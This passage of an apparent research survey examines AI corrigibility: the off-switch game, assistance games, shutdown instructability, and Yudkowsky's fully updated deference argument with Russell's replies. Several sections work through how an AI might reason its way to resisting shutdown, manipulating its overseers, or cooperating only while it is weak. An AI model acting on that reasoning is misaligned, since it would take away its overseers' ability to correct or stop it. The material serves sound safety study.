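|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | Not if the error makes it confident enough | No |
| Confident and right | No | No | No |
| Confident and wrong | No | No | No |
| Expects to become confident | Yes, for now | Not once it is confident enough | No |

The results change if the assistant believes that she never makes mistakes. Her "stop" then convinces it that cancelling would upset her, even if it was 99% sure beforehand that she wouldn't mind. As the off-switch theorem implies, it yields in every case, even when its prior was badly wrong about her feelings, as long as that prior left some chance that she would object. On the second reading, this is an advantage. But the assistant yields only because its model of her leads it to agree with her. If it mistook a serious "stop"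 for a joke, it would have no other reason to obey.

### Heeding "stop" and ceding control

The request for the assistant to give up its access shows that accepting correction can mean two things. It can mean treating "stop" as information about one action, or letting people decide whether the AI runs at all and what goals it has. Uncertainty about an action's value gives the AI a reason to do the first, but not necessarily the second.

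Soares and colleagues illustrate the gap with an AI whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. Its programmers assume that they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. In the version Yudkowsky gives in his Arbital entry on corrigibility, the AI has narrowed its hypotheses to two: either a certain opiate or a certain stimulant gives people the most pleasure. It starts giving people the opiate, and when they resist, it updates and switches to the stimulant. It also resists any attempt to turn it off. The AI treats the complaint as evidence, but no complaint can make it question whether satisfaction is what matters, because all its hypotheses assume that it is.

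The off-switch game cannot represent the difference between dropping an action and switching off, because the AI has only one action to consider and both outcomes are worth 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* describes the game as a model of any situation in which an agent can defer a decision to a human. The AI therefore hands over one decision. To test whether it would also hand over control, the game would need another move in which the AI drops the action but keeps running and keeps the human from using the switch.

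People can alter an agent while it is off, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* points out, so an AI that allows shutdown also allows them to change its goals. Carey and Everitt concentrate on shutdown partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. But a capable AI can foresee what people will do while it is off, and may resist shutdown as a result. If the insurance assistant expects its owner to install a new version that will serve her worse by 3, it will value being off at −3 instead of 0. Dropping the plan and staying on is still worth 0, so it prefers that. The philosopher Simon Goldstein uses this harder test, defining an AI as corrigible if it lets humans change its goals.

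### Letting people correct the AI and helping them do it

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry mainly requires non-interference. A corrigible agent feels no pressure to obstruct its operators when they modify or halt it, and it does not hide its thought processes from them. The entry treats active help, such as rebuilding a broken shutdown button, as a stronger form that designers may not want, since they might prefer an AI that stays passive about its own shutdown. The 2015 definition is stricter and requires the agent at least to report the damage. Potham (2025) proposes systems that become more responsive to human guidance as their capabilities grow, whereas uncertainty-based deference tends to weaken as an AI learns more about its objective.

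The entry also says that a corrigible AI should not take its programmers apart to extract all the information they contain, or work out how they would ideally correct it and then make the correction itself. It should let them correct it even when that doesn't seem to be the right thing to do. An AI that values people only as sources of information about its objective has a reason to use either of the excluded methods whenever it is faster or more accurate than waiting for a correction.

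Under Christiano's broader definition, a corrigible AI helps people stay informed, stay in control, and clarify their preferences. His agent acts on its overseer's current wishes, so in the fourth case it would give up its access to the accounts when she asked, even if it expected to make good use of that access next month.

Such an agent can still be wrong about what its overseer wants now. Christiano argues that this error is easier to avoid than an error about her deeper values. He says an AI doesn't need an accurate model of a person to predict that she wants it to turn off when she presses the off button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. Yudkowsky has objected that such predictions look easy only from a human point of view. Christiano replies that judging whether a plan misleads someone is objectively easier than devising a plan that does. He concedes that an AI that learns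 corrigibility from data could fail in situations unlike its training.

He is less confident in corrigibility that serves as a means to long-term goals. If an AI accepts correction because it shares its overseer's long-term values, a slight divergence between their values could make them adversaries. He applies the same criticism to assistance games, since he expects the values an AI infers to differ somewhat from what people would conclude on reflection. He thinks an AI that wants to satisfy its overseer's current wishes can tolerate more error. Even if it knows those wishes only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would like it to understand them better, so it has a reason to help correct its misunderstandings.

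### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt replace talk of motives with conditions on behaviour. They call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three of them:

- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever the human requests it.
- **Vigilance:** it ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, she should expect to be worse off if it continued.
- **Caution:** its shutdown would leave her no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of utility set at 0.

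Vigilance prevents the AI from using threats, deception or withheld information to avoid a shutdown request. Caution prevents it from making shutdown too dangerous to request. For example, an AI that had become the only thing keeping a hospital's ventilators running could obey every shutdown request and still be safe from shutdown, because no sensible person would request it.

Together these conditions guarantee that the AI's expected value to the human is not negative. Caution means that shutting down has an expected value of at least 0. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, she asks the AI to shut down and it does. If she doesn't ask, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The guarantee does not rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an AI that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might still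 let it run, because the cure outweighs the manipulation.

They contrast this with "shutdown alignment", which requires only that the AI shut down whenever it should, whether or not it follows the human's instruction. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user so that her requests no longer match her wishes. It then works out what she wants and does the opposite of what she asks, so it shuts down exactly when it should. If her wishes changed and she simply wanted it to obey, it would obstruct her, and its expected value would be −1. A chatbot that neither manipulated nor disobeyed her would pass this test.

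Carey and Everitt associate assistance games with shutdown alignment. They prove that uncertainty can force a shutdown-aligned AI to let the human give an accurate instruction and to follow it, provided that the AI controls its own shutdown, is cautious and doesn't always shut down. Even then, the AI is obedient only in the weaker sense, which covers requests that actually arise. If it already knows what the human values, it can be shutdown aligned without her instruction.

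They also give an example of how this can go wrong. An operator has one of three equally likely preferences, and the AI can manipulate her in a way that may distort her report of it. An assistance-game AI manipulates her, then decodes her report using the model of her that it considers more likely. If that model is correct, it does better than an obedient AI, which leaves her alone and acts on her report as given. If the other model is correct, its expected utility is −2/3, compared with 2/3 for the obedient AI.

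Shutdown instructability suits the second reading of corrigibility, since it covers requests that might never arise in practice. It doesn't require the AI to yield for any particular reason. Carey and Everitt regard this as an advantage, because testers can check behaviour without access to the AI's internals. The drawback is that it defines vigilance and caution in terms of the human's true utility function, which designers don't have.

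### Shutdown only where it matters

Thorstad weakens the requirements in Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, in which an agent must shut down when someone presses a button, not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad applies the first two requirements only in specified circumstances, since the right response to a shutdown request may vary with the situation. He also drops the ban on causing a request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to shut it down. For arguments about existential risk, he applies the remaining shutdown requirements only when the agent's actions would cause an existential catastrophe.

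The insurance assistant could ignore its owner every day and still meet this standard. Uncertainty-based deference also comes closer to meeting it than to meeting the 2015 definition, because higher stakes make an AI consult people at levels of confidence where it would otherwise act alone. But whether the standard requires deference depends on what the AI's actions would really do, not on what the AI believes. An AI that wrongly thinks its plan is harmless must still yield, so the confident-and-wrong case arises here too.

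### How much of the dispute is verbal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it allows people to switch it off. They attribute this usage to the 2015 paper, but it covers only part of the first of that paper's four requirements. The other three hardly apply in their game, because the AI carries out the action it has announced, so it cannot deceive the human about its plan, and it has no safety equipment to repair and no successors to build.

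They also describe their model as a way to analyse what an AI does when it is incorrigible, and they warn that an agent with too much confidence in its own evaluations will be difficult to correct. They would therefore predict, as MIRI does, that the insurance assistant that starts at 99% cancels the policy. The assistant that starts at 70% would do the same after enough learning, and whether to call it "corrigible" depends on how the word is defined. The case for relying on uncertainty depends on whether designers can in fact keep an AI's confidence in line with its accuracy.

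## What repeated play, human error and private knowledge do to deference

The off-switch game has one round, one possible action and a human who knows everything the AI knows. Later work drops these simplifying assumptions one at a time. In most of these variants, the AI still has a sound prior and a correct model of how often the human makes mistakes and what kind she makes. If it stops deferring anyway, a better model of her would not restore deference.

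### A hundred rounds instead of one

In their 2022 post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, the AI researchers Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave give the AI several actions to choose from and many rounds to take them in. They also let the AI drop an action and do nothing for the rest of the round while staying switched on, which it can't do in the original game. The human can't force a shutdown in this version. She tells the AI to shut off, and it decides whether to comply.

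In one example, an AI and a human play a game of 100 rounds with two actions, a and b. Each use of a is worth −1 and each use of b +1, but the AI knows neither value. It proposes a in the first round, and the human tells it to shut off. The AI correctly concludes that a is not worth doing. In a one-round game it would now shut off. With 99 rounds left, it does better to sit out the round and propose b in the next one, because it can then use b 99 times if the human approves.

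The AI may prefer to stay on even if it thinks b is probably harmful. Suppose it gives b a 1% chance of being worth 1 and expects it to be harmful otherwise. A rational human will veto b if it is harmful, so staying on to ask has an expected value of 0.01, while shutting off is worth 0. The AI has heeded the human's objection to a and will not try a again, but it has refused the instruction to shut off.

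This happens with a perfectly rational human because she has only two replies. "Off" is her only way of rejecting a, so the AI can't tell whether she objects to that one action or wants the AI to stop altogether. Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the AI running. If b is worth doing, a rational human will say "wait". When she says "off", the AI learns that none of its other actions is worth doing either, so it has no reason to stay on.

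The repair makes her instruction more informative, so it depends on how reliably she gives the right one. Suppose the AI thinks b is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and that she says "off" by mistake 5% of the time when she should say "wait". After an "off", the probability that b is good is 0.025/0.525, or about 4.8%. If the AI can count on a correct answer about b, asking is worth about 99 × 0.048 = 4.7, so the AI again stays on. If asking loses nothing, any chance of a mistaken "off" is enough to make the AI stay on.

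When Freedman and Gleave's agents fail, they typically pause and wait for more information, and they are unlikely to carry out the proposal that prompted the shutdown order. Freedman and Gleave find this somewhat reassuring and therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. A commenter on their post doubted that assistance games come near corrigibility, because they let people correct the AI's beliefs about its objective but not, for instance, the way it forms those beliefs. Pausing is better than carrying out the proposal, but it is little help to a person who wanted the AI off so that she could replace it.

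### The price of asking

People judge a single step more reliably than a long plan that branches on every reply they might give. Freedman and Gleave therefore consider an AI that asks only about small actions. The number of questions then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and each question takes up the human's time. They imagine a household robot that asks its owner whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. The robot would never do anything she disliked, but it would be nearly useless to her.

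An AI that takes into account the time its questions take from the human will sometimes act without asking. In the insurance example (+10 or −20) with a perfect human, the advantage of asking was 20(1 − p), so if each question reduces the payoff by 0.5, the AI stops asking once its confidence p exceeds 0.975. Repetition makes asking more worthwhile when one answer settles many cases. If the same action will come up 100 times and the AI can learn the action's value only from her, a single correct answer at p = 0.99 is worth 20 in total instead of 0.2, so the AI asks early and rarely asks again.

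In the original game, acting without asking means bypassing the off switch, but Freedman and Gleave point out that an AI may act without asking and still shut off when someone tells it to. In a comment on the post, Gleave says he would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its confidence matches how often it is right. He offers this as a reason to doubt that strict corrigibility is desirable. But the 2015 definition never required an AI to seek permission for each step, only to tolerate interruption. His argument therefore counts against equating corrigibility with asking first, but doesn't weaken the demand that an AI stop when told.

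Small steps may also be hard to judge. The same commenter gave the example of a person who approves each bit an AI sends over an internet connection. Every question is simple, but she has no idea what the message will do.

### Which mistakes matter

The earlier results for fallible humans assumed a bell-shaped belief or a single error rate. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Tobias Wängberg and colleagues look for a condition for deference that applies to any belief and any pattern of human error. They treat a person who errs as a rational player whose goal varies at random between maximising her real utility and maximising its exact opposite. This can represent any mistake, because she has only two possible replies and a mistake always means choosing the worse one.

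Five numbers then describe the AI's situation:

- p⁺, the probability that the action is good (with p⁻ = 1 − p⁺ for the probability that it is bad);
- e⁺, its average value if it is good;
- e⁻, its average value if it is bad, which is negative;
- r⁺, the probability that she allows a good action;
- r⁻, the probability that she blocks a bad one.

Acting at once is worth p⁺e⁺ + p⁻e⁻, and asking is worth p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻(1 − r⁻)e⁻. Subtracting one from the other shows that acting is better when

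p⁺(1 − r⁺)e⁺ > p⁻r⁻|e⁻|

The left side is the value her mistaken vetoes would destroy, and the right side is the harm her correct vetoes would prevent. (The printed theorem and its corollary contain misprints; this version follows from the proof.) Asking is better than switching off when p⁺r⁺e⁺ > p⁻(1 − r⁻)|e⁻|.

The condition separates mistaken vetoes from mistaken approvals, which a single error rate combines. Only mistaken vetoes give an AI a reason to take control away from people. With the insurance stakes used earlier, if an anxious owner blocks 20% of good actions but never allows a bad one, the AI acts without asking her once its confidence that the action is good exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If a trusting owner allows 20% of bad actions but never blocks a good one, the AI never bypasses her, however confident it is, because her vetoes are always right. But when its confidence is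 below about 29%, it switches itself off without asking, because the risk that she would approve a bad action is too high.

The formula is exact only if, within each group, her chance of error does not depend on how much is at stake. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and she wrongly blocks half of the small ones and none of the large ones. Her error rate on good actions is 25% and their average value is 10, so the formula gives an expected loss of 2.5 per good action. The true loss is 0.25. Weighting each mistake by the value lost corrects this. An AI that only counted her mistakes would bypass her far too readily, because people tend to be most careful when the stakes are high.

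A commenter on the post about repeated play argued that human irrationality is mostly harmless as long as the AI knows exactly how the person is irrational. That is right about the person's welfare. A correctly informed AI that bypasses the anxious owner raises her expected payoff, but it does so by disobeying her.

### Obedience as the AI learns

The off-switch game takes the AI's uncertainty as given, whereas a real assistant would reduce it by learning from people's orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies that process. In each round, a human orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. The human knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders. She is noisily rational, meaning she usually orders good actions but sometimes makes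 mistakes. The rounds are independent, so the robot's action in one round doesn't affect its later choices.

Milli and colleagues measure a robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward expected if it makes its own choice instead.

Whenever the robot obeys, its extra reward, or autonomy advantage, is zero, because it does what the human ordered. A robot that always obeys therefore gains nothing from its own knowledge, even when it is certain that another action is better. The best possible robot averages over its beliefs about the weights and picks the action with the highest expected value. Its autonomy advantage is never negative, and it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational.

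As the robot's estimate of the weights converges on the truth, it comes to follow an order only when the order is optimal. If the human gives the best order in 70% of rounds, the robot's obedience falls towards 70%. Milli and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. When the human makes more errors, obedience falls more slowly because the robot learns less from each order, but the robot eventually disobeys more often and gains more by doing so.

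These results concern choices between actions. They apply to shutdown only if the robot treats "shut off" as another order whose value it can estimate, and an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to treat it differently.

The paper also looks for a robot that gives people the benefit of the doubt at the start. One candidate ignores any prior and relies on the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that makes the person's orders so far most probable. After one order, this estimate favours weights that make the ordered action the best one, so the robot obeys if any weights could justify the order. A robot that also uses a prior may disobey even the first order, because the prior can outweigh it.

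This property can be used to detect a bad model. Suppose an assistant compares three insurance policies by price and cover alone, and one of them lies exactly halfway between the other two on both. No weighting of price and cover makes the middle policy the single best choice. If the assistant's owner prefers that policy because the insurer answers the phone, and orders the assistant to buy it, the assistant cannot explain the order and would refuse it, even if it were her first. Such refusals should be rare if the model includes everything she cares about.

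Milli and colleagues therefore have the robot obey unconditionally for a trial period. During the trial, it checks whether it would have obeyed each order if that order had been the human's first. If it would have disobeyed too often, it concludes that its model probably lacks a feature and keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the test improved results when features were missing and did not reduce them when the model was complete.

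The fallback departs from the reasoning of the off-switch game. The robot's calculation, based on its faulty model, would lead it to disobey. It obeys because its designers gave it a rule that overrides the calculation when the human's orders stop making sense. Milli and colleagues want robots in the long run to decide intelligently when to follow orders, but want current robots to err on the side of obedience.

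### When each side knows something the other does not

A capable AI will often have read files or run checks that the human has not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Andrew Garber and colleagues at CHAI let the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. They still assume a single round, shared payoffs, a rational human and feedback that doesn't lower the payoff. They then look for the pair of policies, one for each player, that gives the highest expected payoff.

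In their main example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
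|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. She says no on version 1.0, where running the code would be worth −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where it would be worth 2. The expected payoff of always asking is 1.

The best pair of policies does better. The assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, and the human answers as before. Legacy code is then worth 1 on average. Modern code is worth 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where she blocks it, for an average of 2.5. The overall expected payoff is 1.75. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human even though it is uncertain whether its action is good. Theorem 1 of the original paper rules this out when she knows everything the assistant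 knows. Here the assistant bypasses her because she would block legacy code on the machine where it works and allow it on the machine where it fails.

Garber and colleagues identify two simple cases. If the human already knows everything the AI's observations reveal about the situation, as in the original game, then in at least one optimal pair of policies the AI always asks her. If the AI already knows everything her observations reveal, then in at least one optimal pair it never asks. In both cases, one player knows everything the other knows and so can make the decision alone, even without knowing everything about the situation.

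It would be natural to expect deference to rise steadily between these extremes as the human learns more. A variant of the file example shows that it need not. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. She refuses permission to run versions 1.0 and 1.1, because running them loses value on average, and grants it for 2.0. For type A code, her refusals give up a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and prevent a loss of 2 on version 1.1. The assistant is better off asking about both types, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

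If she can see the full version number, she refuses on 1.0 and allows the code on 1.1 and 2.0. Although her decisions are better overall, her veto over type A code now only does harm, because she vetoes it only on version 1.0, where it would have worked. The assistant therefore runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant defers less than it did when she knew less.

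Restricting what the AI knows can also make it defer less often. In an example from the full version of the paper, an assistant offers to fix bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. The attempt always helps a novice. For an expert, it is worth −4 if there are few bugs, −1 if there are some and +2 if there are many. An assistant that can count the bugs asks first unless there are many. One that can't tell "some" from "many" goes ahead without asking in both cases, because the attempt helps on average across the two.

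Letting the two talk first solves this if the AI can convey everything it has observed. She then knows all that it knows, and always asking is optimal again. In the original file example, this raises the expected payoff to 2. Partial communication can make the AI defer less than it would with no communication. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI has three possible observations. It always defers when it can send no information or has three messages to choose from, but with two messages the probability that it defers can be arbitrarily low.

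Garber and colleagues built these examples to show what can happen, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Whenever the AI bypasses the human in these examples, her expected payoff rises. They still regard avoiding shutdown as a concern, because a payoff function may leave out part of what she wants.

### Which capabilities weaken deference

Having more actions to choose from weakens an AI's reason to shut off, even when the human never errs, because any untried action might be worth staying on for. It has less effect on the AI's reason to drop an action the human rejects. Giving her a wider range of replies restores the AI's reason to defer if she uses them reliably. That is harder with longer and more intricate plans, because she will misjudge more of them.

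Knowledge of the world weakens an AI's deference when the AI cannot pass it on. An AI that explains everything it learns can keep deferring at no loss. But if it learns more than a person could take in, it can in effect communicate only part of what it knows, and in these models partial communication has no predictable effect on deference. The AI's skill at explaining therefore matters as much here as how much it knows.

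Greater power to affect the world does not by itself weaken deference. If every gain and loss becomes ten times larger, both sides of Wängberg and colleagues' condition grow by the same factor, so the AI's choice stays the same. If asking a question carries a fixed penalty, larger stakes make the AI more willing to ask.

Loss of deference is harder to offset when it comes from the AI's knowledge of human values. According to the original results, an AI that is certain what an action is worth to a person gains nothing by asking her, and may do worse if she makes mistakes. A "wait" reply or better communication between them would not change this, because the AI already knows what she would be trying to tell it.

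## Whether deference lasts once the AI has learned what it can

An AI that is certain what people want learns nothing about its objective from their objections. In *Problem of fully updated deference*, on Arbital, Yudkowsky discusses an AI that is still uncertain but expects to learn more. He argues that it already has a reason to resist shutdown, because it will serve its objective better once it has finished learning. The article starts with the best case for relying on value uncertainty.

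### Why an uncertain AI might choose shutdown

Suppose an AI gives each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, a one-third probability of being its true objective. No single outcome comes close to the best possible result on all three. The AI also believes that people's behaviour depends on which function is true. If U₂ is true, people pursue their own goals, V₂, and the results are fairly good by U₂, though perhaps not the best possible. The same holds for U₁ and U₃.

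The AI begins to act mainly on U₁, and its programmers walk towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and splits its probability equally between U₂ and U₃. It then has five policies to choose from:

1. Carry on maximising U₁.
2. Switch to maximising U₂.
3. Switch to maximising U₃.
4. Maximise the average of U₂ and U₃.
5. Shut down and leave people to pursue their own goals.

Let c be the compromise outcome that the fourth policy would produce, and let v₂ and v₃ be the outcomes people would produce if U₂ or U₃ were true. The AI prefers shutdown to the compromise when

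½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

The single outcome on the left has to score well on both functions, while each outcome on the right has to score well on only one, because people would produce v₂ only if U₂ were correct. People have this advantage because they know which function is correct and the AI does not.

For example, let a score of 1 be the best the AI could achieve if it knew its true objective, and 0 an outcome with no value by that objective. If maximising the wrong function scores 0, carrying on with U₁ scores 0, and gambling on either U₂ or U₃ scores 0.5 on average. Suppose the compromise also scores 0.5 and people would score 0.7 after a shutdown. The AI then prefers to shut down, even though it could do better than people if it knew what they know.

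A wider range of candidate objectives strengthens this case. If ten objectives were equally likely and the AI divided its resources evenly among them, the compromise might score only 0.1, and people would have to do very little to beat it. But the case holds only if the candidates are hard to combine. In Arbital's counterexample, the only two possible objectives are paperclips and staples. A universe filled half with each would probably score better on average than anything people would plausibly do, so the AI would not shut down.

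### The sixth policy

The list leaves out another option. The AI could avoid being shut down, gather as much evidence as possible about the true objective, and then maximise whatever the evidence supports. Suppose this scores 0.95, a little below 1 because some uncertainty may remain.

| Policy | Expected score on the AI's own target |
|---|---|
| Carry on with U₁ | 0 |
| Gamble on U₂ or on U₃ | 0.5 |
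| Compromise between them | 0.5 |
| Shut down | 0.7 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn, then act | 0.95 |

Resisting is now the best policy unless the AI's penalty for resisting is more than 0.25. Deferring to people made sense because they knew something the AI didn't, but the sixth policy lets the AI learn it and act on it more capably than they can.

How much the AI stands to lose by resisting depends partly on what happens if it fails. If a failed attempt ends in the same shutdown as before, even a 10% chance of success raises the expected score from 0.7 to 0.725. If failure leads to an outcome worth only 0.2, perhaps because the struggle does lasting damage, the AI will resist only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. A weak AI may therefore cooperate simply because it expects to lose, so its cooperation is poor evidence of what it would do with more power.

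Delay also makes learning first less attractive to the AI. If it discounts future results by 1% a month, it will still prefer learning first to shutting down now as long as the delay is less than about 30 months. An AI that cared mostly about the next few days would be easier to stop, but less useful for long projects.

### Why the AI may resist before it has learned

An AI that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect its confidence in U₂ to rise or fall on average. If it expected to be more confident next month, averaged over everything it might learn, it would already be that confident today. But it can predict that it will know more and take the value of that knowledge into account now. The score of 0.95 is the estimate of an AI that still considers U₂ and U₃ equally likely. The insurance assistant reasoned the same way when it kept its access to the accounts because it expected a month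 of messages to settle the question.

Arbital's entry uses T for the utility function the AI would have after updating on all the evidence it could reasonably obtain. The AI can reach T while still uncertain. If the evidence leaves it 60% confident in U₂ and 40% in U₃, with no way to learn more, it maximises 0.6U₂ + 0.4U₃, which is a fixed objective like any other.

The Arbital entry concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI will be about as corrigible as if its designers had given it the target T from the start. If the designers can predict that the AI will eventually want to act without human interference, an AI that is at least as good at prediction can too. The entry suggests that human-level reasoning, or perhaps less, would be enough. The same incentive leads the AI to resist changes to its prior or learning rule, because an AI that learned a different target would do worse as measured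 by T.

An AI that is still learning T resists shutdown like one that already has T, but the two don't behave alike in every way. The AI that is still learning needs people to learn T, so it has a reason to keep them alive and willing to talk, and to avoid irreversible actions in the meantime. But needing people in this way doesn't give it a reason to let them switch it off.

Arbital argues that if the programmers approached the button, the AI would treat this as a sign that its own learning could go wrong, update on it like any other evidence, and then trust the result. To shut down, it would have to believe that its conclusions would be worse than people's even after it had allowed for their objection. The entry compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death, who predicts people's choices almost perfectly, tells a man that his final decision will be wrong, whether he stays in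 Damascus or flees to Aleppo. The man can't escape by changing his mind, because the prediction covers that too. The entry offers the puzzle as a possible starting point for research, not as a design.

### Why hiding the answer does not help

A designer could try to remove the sixth policy by making the AI believe that it can never learn from observation whether U₂ or U₃ is true. Staying on to learn would then score no better than the compromise, and shutdown would score higher, 0.7 to 0.5.

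This belief conflicts with the AI's reason for deferring. If people behaved identically whether U₂ or U₃ was true, they would produce the same outcome in both cases. That outcome could not average more than 0.5, because the compromise already has the highest average score of any single outcome (assuming people can't achieve anything that the AI can't). To score 0.7, people must behave differently in the two cases, and an AI that watches them can use the difference to work out which case it is in.

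The designer could instead make the AI's uncertainty unrelated to anything people do. As Arbital points out, the AI would then have no reason to defer to them. It would search for evidence until it concluded that none existed, and then maximise the average of the remaining candidate utility functions.

There is one gap in this reply. The AI must be able to see the informative behaviour while it is still running. If people would reveal what they value only through what they built over the years after shutting it down, it could not learn this from a few questions. It could, however, ask to stay on and watch without interfering, and Russell's defence of assistance games turns on a plan of this kind. (Some researchers have also proposed ways to keep an AI's uncertainty from ever running out.)

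### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, published in October 2022, explains the argument and includes replies from both men. In his toy version, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and guesses that the colour is blue. Its makers argue that it should let them shut it down, because they would then fill the universe with things they value, probably in the right colour. The AI instead asks them what the colour is, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. Alexander adds that the same reasoning applies even if the AI's target differs from human values by only 0.1%.

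Russell made three objections. First, he disputed the claim that nobody knows how to make an AI play an assistance game, which he thought was true only of systems based on deep learning. He pointed out that AlphaZero still searches a tree of possible moves, as older programs did. Yudkowsky conceded that researchers can train some powerful systems to pursue simple goals in artificial environments with clear rules. But he doubted that such training would still give the intended result in a general intelligence that could build other AIs. He also doubted that anyone could make such a system pursue actual paperclips rather than a camera image of them.

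Later work supports Russell on the narrower point. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, which combines deep learning with search, as the first scalable approach to solving assistance games. AssistanceZero doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's doubts, though, because its goals concern blocks in a simulated world that it can observe directly.

Russell's second objection was to Alexander's remark that learning human values only moves the problem up a level, since someone still has to write the rules for learning them correctly. He compared the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over trying to guess the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly far simpler than the preferences themselves. He accepted that this was progress towards a Sovereign, the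 kind of AI that nobody needs to stop. But if the rule leads the AI to a target people don't want, the AI will pursue it anyway, and having learned it by studying people won't make the AI accept shutdown.

Russell argued that the AI would let people switch it off. He said that an AI starting from a weak prior will act cautiously and ask permission while it still has something to learn, and that it should never become absolutely certain of something false. Yudkowsky replied that the AI will stop exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, which can happen well before it is certain. He added that the AI can predict this and will defend itself in the meantime.

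Russell also applied the off-switch game to the sixth policy. In that game, the AI announces its plan and lets the human decide, unless it is already certain what she will choose. Here the plan is to do nothing and keep observing. If the AI can't be sure that people would allow this, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it has a reason to ask them. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell asked, "what's the issue?" Alexander prints no direct answer to this from Yudkowsky.

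Alexander considered the decisive question to be whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that could not be corrected. Russell said that the critics' example makes the AI certain of a terrible objective, which could happen only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except paperclips in three colours. He added that a prior might exclude the true objective and still allow one that gives people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had. An AI that pursued that objective would probably serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

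Yudkowsky's final reply did not depend on certainty or on a prior that narrow. He claimed that under any rule anyone can now state, the AI will stop looking for evidence while its average estimate is still so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He added that even if a perfect rule existed, an AI whose makers had left out one line of its code would not let them add it.

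### What a press of the button tells the AI

Russell's off-switch argument and the sixth policy seem to imply that the same AI should act in opposite ways. The difference comes from what the AI believes about the people who control the off switch.

Suppose the AI proposes the whole sixth policy, including the final step of acting on what it has learned. If people know its true objective and never make mistakes, they will stop it only when shutdown is better by that objective. Once they press the button, the AI can no longer expect staying on to score 0.95, so it shuts down. Arbital's example assumes only that people pursue V and that the results are fairly good by U, so they may press the button when staying on would score higher by U. The AI can then accept the press as evidence against U₁ and still think it should keep running.

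The earlier scores show how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose staying on scores 0.95 if the AI's learning goes well and 0.2 if it goes badly. After the press, let b be the probability it gives to its learning going badly. It prefers shutdown when

0.95(1 − b) + 0.2b < 0.7

which means that b must be more than one third. If the AI considers people infallible about its objective, a press tells it that staying on must be worse, so b is 1 and it always yields. If it knows that they make mistakes, and it has already learned a great deal about them, the press may leave b well below one third.

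Russell's reply is therefore strongest early in learning, when the AI has a broad prior and good reason to think people know better, and weaker once it understands their values and mistakes. His question about harmless observation also leaves out what the AI will do afterward. Watching people may not harm them, but the AI wants to keep running so that it can act on what it sees. It could ask them again before acting, but by then it would expect to learn nothing from the answer.

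Yudkowsky's argument also applies if the AI thinks observation might cause harm, because the AI resists if it expects to gain more than it loses.

### Whether a Bayesian ever finishes learning

A different defence denies that an AI ever becomes fully updated. A commenter on Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), which criticises plans to fix an AI's flaws gradually with its own help, argued that an AI which reasons well can always change its mind. People are very confident that the sun rises in the east, but they would soon revise that belief if it stopped doing so. Similarly, an AI that saw an event it had considered a billion-to-one chance should suspect that its list of hypotheses was incomplete and look for new ones.

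The commenter is right that an AI with no zeros in its prior can always change its confidence, but wrong that a very high probability is as likely to fall at the next update as to rise. Only the average change has to be zero, so a confident AI usually gains a little confidence and occasionally loses a larger amount. When the insurance assistant is 99% confident that its owner would be glad, it expects to hear "stop" about 11% of the time, and its confidence then falls to about 92%. The other 89% of the time, its confidence rises to about 99.9%.

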